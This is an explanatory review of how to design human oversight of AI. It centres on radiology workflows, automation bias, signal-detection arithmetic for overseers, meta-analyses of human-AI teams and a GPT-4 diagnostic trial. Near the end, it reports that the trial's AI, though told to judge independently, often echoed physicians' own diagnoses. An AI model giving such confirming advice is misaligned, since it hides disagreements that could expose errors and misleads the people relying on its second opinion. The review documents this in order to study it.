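# Human-centered and machine-centered designs for AI oversight, and what the evidence says about them

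## Two ways to design human oversight of an AI

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and its output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight matters most where a mistake can hurt someone, as in medicine, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for high-risk systems.

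The *overseer* is the person expected to notice and correct the AI's errors. The overseer can be a separate auditor but is often the AI's user, such as a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before signing it.

Designers can set up human oversight of the same AI in two ways. The *machine-centered framing* starts with the AI's workflow and adds a person wherever its output needs review or approval. The *human-centered framing* starts with a decision that a person is responsible for and fits the AI to the needs of that decision. Few researchers use these labels, and many real systems mix the two approaches.

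### One AI in two hospitals

Suppose a program analyzes chest X-rays. It computes a probability for each of about ten possible findings, marks suspicious areas with a heat map, and can draft a report. An emergency doctor sends the X-ray of a 67-year-old woman who is short of breath and asks whether she has pneumonia. The program mislabels an old scar as pneumonia and misses a small nodule behind the heart that could be cancer.

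One hospital has built its workflow around the program's draft report. By the time the radiologist opens the film, the program has already processed it. She sees the image next to a finished report that lists pneumonia, with a heat map over the scar and a probability of 88%. She can accept or reject the finding, type additions, and sign. The screen prompts her only to judge whether the pneumonia is real, and nothing on it points to the nodule. Her signature still makes her responsible for the whole report, including anything the program left out. The hospital's managers track how many reports she finishes per hour and how often she accepts the drafts.

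Another hospital has bought the same program and started from the emergency doctor's question. Its radiologist opens the film with the program's output hidden. She searches the image, writes down what she finds and how sure she is, and commits to a diagnosis. The program then shows her where its reading differs from hers. It flags the scar, and she looks again and keeps or changes her diagnosis. She is responsible for the diagnosis, and the program's output is one piece of evidence for it. The hospital checks her diagnoses against later scans. The program still misses the nodule, so the patient depends on the radiologist's own search, which this workflow requires.

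Arrangements in which a person approves an AI's draft already exist. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided and then, after a four-week gap, reported the same X-rays with AI. The tool showed each AI finding as a tag with a heat map and a probability. The radiologists agreed or disagreed with each finding, and those they agreed with went into a structured report. Median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays the AI had sorted as normal.

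These radiologists did not simply accept the AI's findings; they removed at least one in 46.7% of cases. They added findings of their own in only 3.1% of cases. This may be because the AI missed very little, or because the radiologists searched less where it had marked nothing. The study measured time but not diagnostic accuracy, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

Vendors are moving the same way. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) described Aidoc's chest X-ray drafting tool, which had received breakthrough designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This status speeds up review but doesn't permit sale. Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own tool in November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The company reported that,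 across 14 kinds of finding, its drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This is a reason to show radiologists a draft, and defenders of human-first reading have to answer it. The announcement doesn't report how often radiologists catch the drafts' own mistakes.

A single product can also frame oversight differently at different points of use, so a buyer cannot assign one framing to the whole product. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), training material from a European research project, includes an exercise in which readers review a mock chest X-ray system. When the system is more than 95% confident that a film is normal, it drafts a report that the radiologist can accept with one click. On abnormal films, it highlights regions and lists likely findings. After the radiologist signs a report, the system compares it with its own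 interpretation and flags large discrepancies for another look.

### Where the contrast comes from

The terms "human-centered" and "machine-centered" come from Donald Norman, a psychologist and engineer who was later a vice president at Apple. In his essay *Being Analog*, he set out two paired lists, which he credits in the notes to his 1993 book *Things That Make Us Smart*.

| View | People | Machines |
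|---|---|---|
| Machine-centered | Vague | Precise |
| | Disorganized | Orderly |
| | Distractible | Undistractible |
| | Emotional | Unemotional |
| | Illogical | Logical |
| Human-centered | Creative | Unoriginal |
| | Compliant | Rigid |
| | Attentive to change | Insensitive to change |
| | Resourceful | Unimaginative |

People do worse in every comparison in the upper half and better in every one in the lower half. Norman's answer to which is preferable was "Neither: we need both," since people are good at qualitative judgment and special circumstances, and machines at consistent calculation. He objected to making people adapt to machines. In *People-Centered (Not Tech-Driven) Design*, Norman (2018) wrote that technologists automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who must then supply continual attention and precision, which they are bad at. When they fail, investigators call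 it human error. David Woods had analyzed a similar problem in computer decision aids in 1985.

Norman was writing about assembly lines, data entry and driving, and his argument applies only in part to AI oversight. Checking a stream of mostly correct drafts for the rare wrong one is the sort of work he thought people should not have to do, but so is searching hundreds of mostly normal X-rays unaided. One could fairly conclude from his argument that the machine should do the searching. A hospital can learn from his lists why the person's task needs designing, but not which of the two workflows to choose.

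### Who decides, and whose performance counts

In December 2024, *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues) revived the contrast in a form closer to today's AI. It argued that many systems called "human-in-the-loop" are really the reverse, "AI-in-the-loop". The paper uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people supply labels, corrections or advice. In its example, a video recommender, a person can correct an inappropriate choice, but the program weighs that feedback and still decides what to show.

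In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person is in control and the AI supports them. For example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the AI points out the diabetes and suggests that the physician reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and has to come first or, if she did not know about the diabetes, change the prescription. She could treat the patient without the AI, but the recommender could not work without its AI.

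Developers judge a human-in-the-loop system by the model's accuracy and similar scores. Natarajan and colleagues argue that an AI-in-the-loop system should instead be tested on how it affects the person's decisions and the goal behind them, such as patients' health. The sources of bias also differ, because a person can misread a correct output.

The distinction separates the two hospitals well by what they measure, since one counts finished reports and accepted drafts while the other checks the radiologist's diagnoses. It separates them less well by who decides, because a radiologist signs every report in both, and that formal authority can hide how little the radiologist actually decides. *Metis AI* (2026) explains why this happens in tasks that depend on norms and relationships. To know whether a recommendation is appropriate, the reviewer has to redo the judgment that the system presents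 as finished. The paper calls the alternative "human-in-the-lead". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a person can sensibly weigh a narrow tool's output against context the tool lacks, but that when a general-purpose AI performs the whole analysis, its users save time only to the extent that they relax their oversight.

The Singapore radiologists are a partial counterexample, since they rejected findings in almost half the cases and still saved most of their time. But their tool was limited to ten target findings.

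Natarajan and colleagues add that one type of system usually sits inside the other. For example, checking a prescription for drug interactions is well defined and suits automation, but the diagnosis around it does not. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. In *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026), human-in-the-loop means that the AI works alone and escalates exceptions. Natarajan and colleagues count it as collaboration when a physician picks a treatment from AI-generated candidates, which is close to approving a draft. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept that the loop metaphor fits some contexts, but not the deployed decision systems that now dominate. They argue that using the metaphor indiscriminately suggests safety while obscuring both the process and its outcome.

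### What a study can vary

Experimenters can change particular features of the work, but they cannot switch a "framing" on or off. The two hospitals differ in five of those features.

One difference between designs is whether the person or the AI judges first. In an *AI-first* order, the person sees the AI's answer before forming their own. In a *human-first* order, they commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, makes much the same distinction. In "concurrent" reading, the output is available throughout, while in "second" reading, the clinician interprets the image conventionally before the output appears. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two designs that differed in almost nothing but this order. Nineteen veterinary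 radiologists looked for 33 findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's flags and confidence scores alongside the image, while the others recorded provisional diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the same flags and scores, and could then revise.

Designers also choose what the AI shows. In *recommendation-driven support*, the AI proposes an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and the person accepts or rejects it. In *hypothesis-driven support*, the AI gives evidence for and against the options the person chooses to examine, and it doesn't have to recommend one. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores this approach, which it calls "evaluative AI". In *critiquing*, the AI checks the person's own work and comments only where it finds a problem, as with the steroid prescription.

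Designs also differ in whether the AI's output appears on every case, on request, or only past some threshold. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) takes a machine-centered approach. Its AI agent carries out a task by itself and calls a person when the risk is high or its confidence is low. The design specifies when to call, whom to call, what kind of response to request, and which channel to use. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approvals may indicate that an action is safe to automate. But they may equally indicate that the approver has stopped looking. *MDEF-AI* proposes, on theoretical grounds, that clinicians take the absence of an alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, and do so more as they come to trust the system. Critiquing runs the same risk, because it depends on the AI staying quiet most of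 the time.

Oversight designs that use the same screen can differ in who is told they are responsible, and for what. A hospital can tell its radiologist that she is responsible for the diagnosis, tell her that she is responsible for checking a draft, or say nothing about responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn against oversight that makes people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm.

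Finally, someone has to choose how to measure success. The Singapore study measured it in minutes. The FDA requires makers of the image-analysis software covered by its guidance to show that clinicians perform better with the device, so the person's performance is tested even when the product's designer started from the machine.

Order is the easiest of these features to manipulate, but it is only part of the difference between the two designs. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customized to work with physicians on difficult diagnoses. In one arm of the trial, physicians consulted the AI from the outset, but the design was still human-centered because the system was built to broaden the physicians' own reasoning. It offered five possible diagnoses and seven next steps where the task asked for three of each, and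 the physicians still had to name the evidence for and against each diagnosis themselves. Conversely, a hospital that makes its radiologist record an opinion first, but then treats every departure from the AI as her error to explain, has a machine-centered design with a human-first order.

### How oversight goes wrong, and what to measure

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation does not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, calls the two forms errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist who accepts the scar as pneumonia makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks the nodule because the draft omits it makes an error of omission.

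*Anchoring* is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgment. It can happen even when people have no special trust in machines. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people also find it hard to reverse their own decisions, so asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may anchor them to their own first answer instead.

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. Both terms describe what a person did, whatever the cause. Under-reliance gets less attention, but *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, gives an example from Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. In a study of 227 radiologists, an AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard accuracy measure, yet its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output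 too little weight. *Deskilling*, the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on automation, happens more slowly and may go unnoticed until the AI fails.

Four outcomes allow a comparison of designs: AI errors caught, final accuracy, human skill kept and time spent. Final accuracy here means *joint performance*, the accuracy of the person and the AI working together, as distinct from either alone. It can move in the opposite direction from the number of errors caught. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *u* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Then

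final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose the AI reads 90 films out of 100 correctly. An overseer who corrects six of its ten errors but spoils five correct readings ends with 91 correct. Another who corrects only four errors but spoils nothing ends with 94. With an AI this accurate, an overseer improves the result only if the share of errors she corrects (*c*) is more than nine times the share of correct readings she spoils (*u*). If the AI is right 99% of the time, *c* must be more than 99 times *u*. A study that reports only the errors caught can therefore make a suspicious overseer look better than she is.

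To measure skill, a researcher has to take the AI away and test the person alone, preferably after months of use. Time is simpler to record and can determine which design is chosen in practice. Changi General Hospital's radiologists reported 145,063 chest X-rays in a year. If a design gave up the median saving of about a minute and a half per X-ray, they would spend very roughly 3,500 more hours a year on this work.

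## Why the person's place in the design should matter: the theory

In the 1980s, researchers writing about expert systems, process plants and cockpits argued against using people to screen a machine's conclusions. Much of the case rests on argument and small studies, but simple arithmetic shows when it should hold, and a large body of experiments now allows a partial test.

### The user as data gatherer and filter

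In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, then at Westinghouse's research center, analyzed a "hypothetical computer consultant" modeled on the expert systems of the day. The user starts a session and types in the data the program asks for. The program offers a solution, sometimes with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. The designers focus mainly on making the solution usually correct. They leave the user to collect the data and filter out bad solutions, so the person serves as an interface between the machine and the world. This is an early form of the machine-centered framing, in which the machine supports the person by recommending solutions.

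Woods's first objection was that the program controls the exchange, including what is asked and when. He cited human factors research showing that machine control can harm both users and the performance of the whole system. He thought users' resistance was more often a symptom of a poor fit between person and machine than a problem of acceptance, which is how designers tended to treat it. Some designers even suggested letting physicians enter facts they thought important, whether or not the program used them.

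The user also faces what Woods called a responsibility-authority double bind. She is responsible for the outcome and may in principle override the machine, but in practice she can only accept or reject what it offers. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for her, she may never override the machine. Or she may find reasons to reject everything. Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together.

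A human operator can be held liable for a crash even when the machine gives almost no warning. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a fatal crash in 2018 in which an Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but first warned its operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had allegedly been watching a phone, bore all the criminal and civil liability, and Uber bore none.

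Filtering is also hard, and Woods found that researchers knew very little about how well people do it. They didn't know whether users could spot a bad solution because it looked odd for that type of problem, or because they remembered where the machine tended to fail. The displays gave users little help. A program's likelihood scores were often good only for ranking, but the screen showed them as if the sizes of the gaps between them were meaningful.

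Finally, filtering takes expertise, and people keep expertise by using it. A user who stops solving problems may lose the ability to recognize a wrong answer. Researchers have since tried to measure this loss in clinicians. Good explanations might help users keep their expertise, but according to Woods, some developers of diagnostic systems dismissed efforts to provide them because a user who learned from them could leave and compete with the company.

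He concluded that a person and machine paired this way would probably do no better than the machine alone, and might do worse. He proposed starting instead from whatever makes the decision difficult. For example, people who fixate on one hypothesis need help widening their search, and a machine that proposes its own answer may narrow it further. He favored programs that critique the user's plan and displays that organize the evidence. He still thought automation was a viable solution where the work itself is dangerous.

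Woods's consultant was hypothetical, but he and two colleagues later studied people using a real expert system. *The Role of Information Technology in Emergency Management* (Vicente, 1987) summarizes their case study, reporting that users had difficulty when a problem lay outside the program's competence, when unusual conditions called for adaptation, and when they had to recover from an error. A single case study can't show how common these difficulties are. Woods and his colleagues distinguished a "prosthesis", which replaces a deficient human ability, from an "instrument", which a competent person uses. Vicente preferred instruments but warned against taking the distinction too strictly.

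### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), published two years before Woods's article, described related problems in industrial control rooms and aircraft. Like Norman later, she objected to designers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. She examined two of the tasks left to operators.

One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

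The other task is monitoring. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator has to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than she does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

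That goes too far for many AI systems, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A radiologist can look at a region the program has marked and dismiss it as an old scar in seconds. The argument is stronger for omissions. To find a nodule the program missed, she has to search the whole film, just as she would without the program's draft.

Keeping people active has drawbacks too. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Human-first designs could add work in the same way. To preserve operators' skill, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

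### How good does a filter have to be?

Woods suggested in a footnote that signal detection theory could describe the person's filtering. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, the theory separates how well a person can tell two states of the world apart from how cautiously they respond. A plain accuracy score mixes the two together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score tests in which people check AI-assisted work.

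Suppose each AI output gives the overseer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and she rejects any output that looks bad enough to cross her threshold. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs she rejects and *F* the share of right outputs she rejects. If the impressions in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, her ability to tell the groups apart is

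*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, and *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages. When *d′* is zero, she is guessing. Her threshold is separate from *d′*, and Peh and colleagues treat over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient.

In an invented example, an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its overseer rejects 5% of the right outputs, or 45 cases. She also rejects about 26 of the 100 wrong outputs if her *d′* is 1, and about 64 if it is 2.

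Rejecting a wrong answer only helps if she then finds the right one. Suppose her replacement is right 70% of the time when the AI was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. The first figure is higher because she may return to the AI's answer or an equivalent one. She then replaces 13 or 14 correct answers with wrong ones. With a *d′* of 1 she corrects about 16 wrong answers, and joint accuracy is 90.2%, barely above the AI's own 90%. With a *d′* of 2 she corrects about 38, and joint accuracy is 92.5%.

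Telling the weaker overseer to be more suspicious would make the result worse. If she lowers her threshold until she rejects 20% of correct outputs, she catches 56 errors instead of 26, but joint accuracy falls to 88%. The design has to raise *d′* to improve the result.

An overseer's *d′* depends partly on her skill and partly on what the design lets her see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether signs of a problem are accessible, observable and timely from whether the person can detect them. If a draft report leaves out the area behind the heart, it gives the overseer no sign of the nodule missed there. Her *d′* for omissions may then be close to zero, even if she is good at rejecting false findings.

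Joint accuracy is also a poor measure of the overseer when the AI is strong. Peh and colleagues define the "AI floor" as the success rate of someone who simply submits the AI's output. In their model of test questions, the information a question provides about the person falls to a fraction 1 − (floor ÷ the person's success rate). With a floor of 90% and a success rate of 92.5%, about 3% of the information remains. Evaluators therefore need to measure *H* and *F* separately, on cases with known answers, to find out what an overseer contributes.

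### A second answer instead of a filter

A person can filter a machine's solutions by solving the problem independently and comparing answers, as the radiologist in the human-first hospital does. Woods doubted this approach because it leaves the double bind in place and gives the system two parts that do the same job. Engineers call such a design redundant, as opposed to diverse. Woods left open which kind is more reliable for people and machines, but he thought redundancy might help with human inconsistency or memory lapses.

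Suppose the same AI has a partner who works alone, is right 80% of the time, and errs independently of it. She is right in 80 of the 100 cases the AI got wrong, so 80 of its errors show up as disagreements, more than even the better filter caught. (This assumes that both give the same wrong answer in the other 20.) But she is also wrong in 180 of the 900 cases the AI got right, so 69% of the 260 disagreements are her errors.

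Someone has to settle those disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the human's. If the person deciding chooses the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, final accuracy ranges from 80% if she never chooses it to 90%, the AI's own accuracy, if she always does. If she instead decides correctly in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 80% of those where it is wrong, final accuracy reaches 92.8%.

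Much of this benefit depends on the partner's errors being independent of the AI's. People and AI often struggle with the same cases, such as blurred films or unusual diseases. Suppose the partner is still right 80% of the time overall, but on only 40 of the AI's 100 errors. Now 40 AI errors surface as disagreements instead of 80, and she is wrong on 140 cases that the AI got right. With the same skill at settling disagreements, final accuracy drops to 90.4%, which removes nearly all of the benefit even though neither party has become less accurate.

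Anchoring is a reason to have the person form her own answer before she sees the AI's. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may repeat its mistakes, which makes their errors overlap more. Hiding the AI's answer at first removes that cause of overlap, but the two can still make the same errors on cases that are hard for both.

There is evidence that human and AI errors differ enough to be useful. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because their systematic errors differed and canceled out. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also found that aggregating independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy.

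Both results weaken Woods's doubt about redundancy, but neither fully describes a doctor deciding whether to change her mind. In the example above, with one person, one AI and only their two answers to go on, the best rule is always to follow the AI. Doing better than the AI alone requires more voters or some measure of confidence. A formula that overrules the responsible doctor would also recreate the double bind.

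### When the AI outgrows the person

In the table, the overseers' abilities stay the same and only the AI changes. The results are quite different when the AI is right 99% of the time.

| Overseer | Final accuracy, AI 90% right | Final accuracy, AI 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter, *d′* = 1 | 90.2% | 97.7% |
| Filter, *d′* = 2 | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| Independent partner | 92.8% | 95.7% |
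| Partner with overlapping errors | 90.4% | 95.4% |

Every overseer now lowers accuracy. The independent partner lowers it more than either filter does, because she is wrong in 198 of her 206 disagreements with the AI. She would have to settle 96% of disagreements correctly to avoid lowering accuracy.

A filter could adapt by rejecting less. With a *d′* of 2 and the same replacement answers as before, a filter using the best threshold rejects about one in 600 correct outputs, catches fewer than two of the ten errors, and raises accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this ideal overseer from someone who approves everything without looking.

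These figures treat all errors as equally harmful. If a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, the overseer should reject more, and a human check may be worthwhile even when it lowers plain accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide a human strength. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) distinguishes an AI that is more accurate on average from one that beats the human both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. If the AI is only more accurate on average, the person may still be better at one of those tasks, and a designer could assign it to her.

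### One final check or repeated exchanges

Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to model a human-in-the-loop system as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. The person is that outside source, or oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different final outputs.

Under "trivial monitoring", the program makes no real queries, so the person can stop it or let it finish but cannot change what it computes. Under "endpoint action", the program makes exactly one real query and returns the person's answer as its output, which corresponds to a many-one reduction. Under "involved interaction", the program makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

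Their example is a route planner. It can propose one route for the driver to take or ignore, or offer several and let the driver choose. It can also start from "I want to visit my sibling", ask when the driver is leaving and what needs to come along, and end up suggesting the train.

A system can solve more problems by querying a person repeatedly than by querying the same person once at the end, even if the person's ability stays fixed. This explains in formal terms why approving or rejecting a finished answer is such a narrow role. Adding questions does not by itself remove the limit. A designer could replace a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice among 2²⁰ (about a million) options, and the computation would be almost equivalent. No person could make that choice, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people do not behave like abstract oracles.

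That caveat limits what we can conclude about oversight from the theory. It describes which problems a system could solve, not how often a tired or anchored person would solve them correctly. It also doesn't correspond exactly to the two framings. For example, in the human-first hospital, the radiologist gives a diagnosis, sees the program's comparison and answers again. This fixed number of turns is one of the intermediate cases that the paper sets aside.

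Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where the stakes are high, but they note that it may be impossible to tell afterward whether the person or the AI caused a failure. The person's answers change what the AI does next, while the AI's questions influence how the person sees the problem. A single decision at the end is easier to attribute, even when the person making it had little influence.

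### Do people and AI together beat the AI alone?

Woods's prediction can be compared with the results of a large meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The papers yielded 370 effect sizes in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

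People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but they did worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A study that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can therefore report a clear benefit even when the AI alone would have done better.

The average conceals opposite results. Where the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54, much as Woods expected. Where the human was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same interface and equally accurate AI on different tasks:

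| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the terms used above, such people have a higher *d′*. The hotel figures also fit the arithmetic of disagreement. If human and AI errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 69% of disagreements. A final accuracy of 69% would then mean that people settled only about 60% of disagreements correctly, so they would have done better by always deferring to the AI.

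The results also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among set options, combinations did worse than the better party alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better by 0.19. This gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two task types was. Accepting or rejecting an AI's finding is a decision task, so the result for decision tasks is the relevant one for most oversight.

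In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The meta-analysis therefore mostly tests the arrangement Woods criticized, and it supports his prediction where the AI is the stronger party. It offers little evidence about his alternatives, because only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant. Results also varied enormously between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023, the overall loss disappears and there is no clear effect in either direction.

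The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) recoded all 74 studies and found that participants typically attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without learning which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

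Combinations scored 0.12 above the better party with feedback and 0.17 below it without, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained itself, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, though the gain was again uncertain. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Still, the pattern makes sense if filtering is a skill, since people can hardly learn where an AI fails if nobody tells them when it has failed. The human-first hospital already checks diagnoses against later scans, and this pattern is a reason to show the radiologist the results.

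The shortfall persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 effect sizes that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

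Combinations did better in both respects when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This partly supports Woods's preference for diversity over redundancy, and for fitting the AI to particular needs within a decision. But the comparison is exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether the division itself produced the gain.

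## Clinical experiments on who judges first

The main theoretical reason to have doctors judge first is that their errors should then overlap less with the AI's. Clinical researchers have rarely varied the order alone. Most of the experiments below changed a related factor, such as whether the opinion a radiologist checks comes from an AI or a colleague.

### Diagnosis with the AI first or second

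*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the customized GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, compared the two orders directly. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each spent an hour on up to six written cases drawn from real patients. The 27 AI-first physicians pasted each case into the system at the start and used its output while writing their answers. The 43 human-first physicians wrote their own answers using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the same system and kept or revised what they had written. The system could also show its opinion and the physician's side by side, with brief criticisms of each diagnosis. It was meant to show this comparison automatically to human-first physicians, while AI-first physicians could choose to see it.

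Graders scored each case on a 19-point scale without knowing which arm the answer came from. The AI-first physicians averaged 85% and the human-first physicians 82%. The 75% average for physicians with conventional resources alone comes from the human-first physicians' initial answers, so their gain of about seven points compares the same people before and after using AI. Some of that gain may come from taking a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

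The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.7-point advantage for human-first to a 7.6-point advantage for AI-first. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher than human-first physicians (interval 1.1 to 16) on the items closest to patient care, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The two groups did not differ on the section where physicians listed evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point result was one of several secondary comparisons and needs to be replicated, but it goes against the prediction that human-first should do better.

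Having physicians judge first didn't save time either. Cases took 688 seconds on average, against 631 with AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the human-first group had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding these six raised the group's average to 723 seconds, and the gap of a minute and a half was statistically significant.

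Consulting the AI sometimes made answers worse. On the final diagnosis and next steps, human-first physicians' scores rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 fell by one point out of four. AI-first physicians never recorded an unaided answer, so the trial cannot show how often they would have done better without the AI. Human-first designs have the practical advantage of recording what the person thought before the AI could influence them.

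The trial's abstract gives the AI's score when working alone as 90%, but its results section gives 87%. Both figures also appear in the 2025 preprint by Everett and colleagues. The 90% is probably a rounded median, which the journal version reports as 89.5%. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the right figure to compare with them. It is based on only 30 AI answers and was not statistically different from the scores of the physicians who used the AI. There is no sign here that either order made the physician and AI together better than the AI alone.

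An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and scoring but gave physicians an ordinary chatbot, and found no significant benefit. Everett and colleagues plausibly credit the improvement in their own trial to their system's collaborative design. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so physicians may also have become better at using it.

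### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

Changing the order also changed the AI's advice, so the trial does not isolate the effect of order. Human-first physicians gave the system their answers along with the case. The system was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but it often did not. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each arm. In the human-first sample, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had seen only the case, its list contained all three of a human-first physician's diagnoses 3% of the time. For next steps, overlap was complete 52% of the time in the human-first sample and 24% of the time when the AI had seen only the case.

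Many human-first physicians therefore received a second opinion that partly repeated their own. The repetition removed disagreements that might have exposed an error, and a physician could easily mistake it for confirmation. AI-first physicians may have scored higher on the final diagnosis because they got more independent advice, even if seeing it first anchored them. The trial cannot separate these effects. The study of veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues avoided the problem because its program showed the same flags in either order. Everett and colleagues cite it as evidence that radiologists anchor on AI output they see first.

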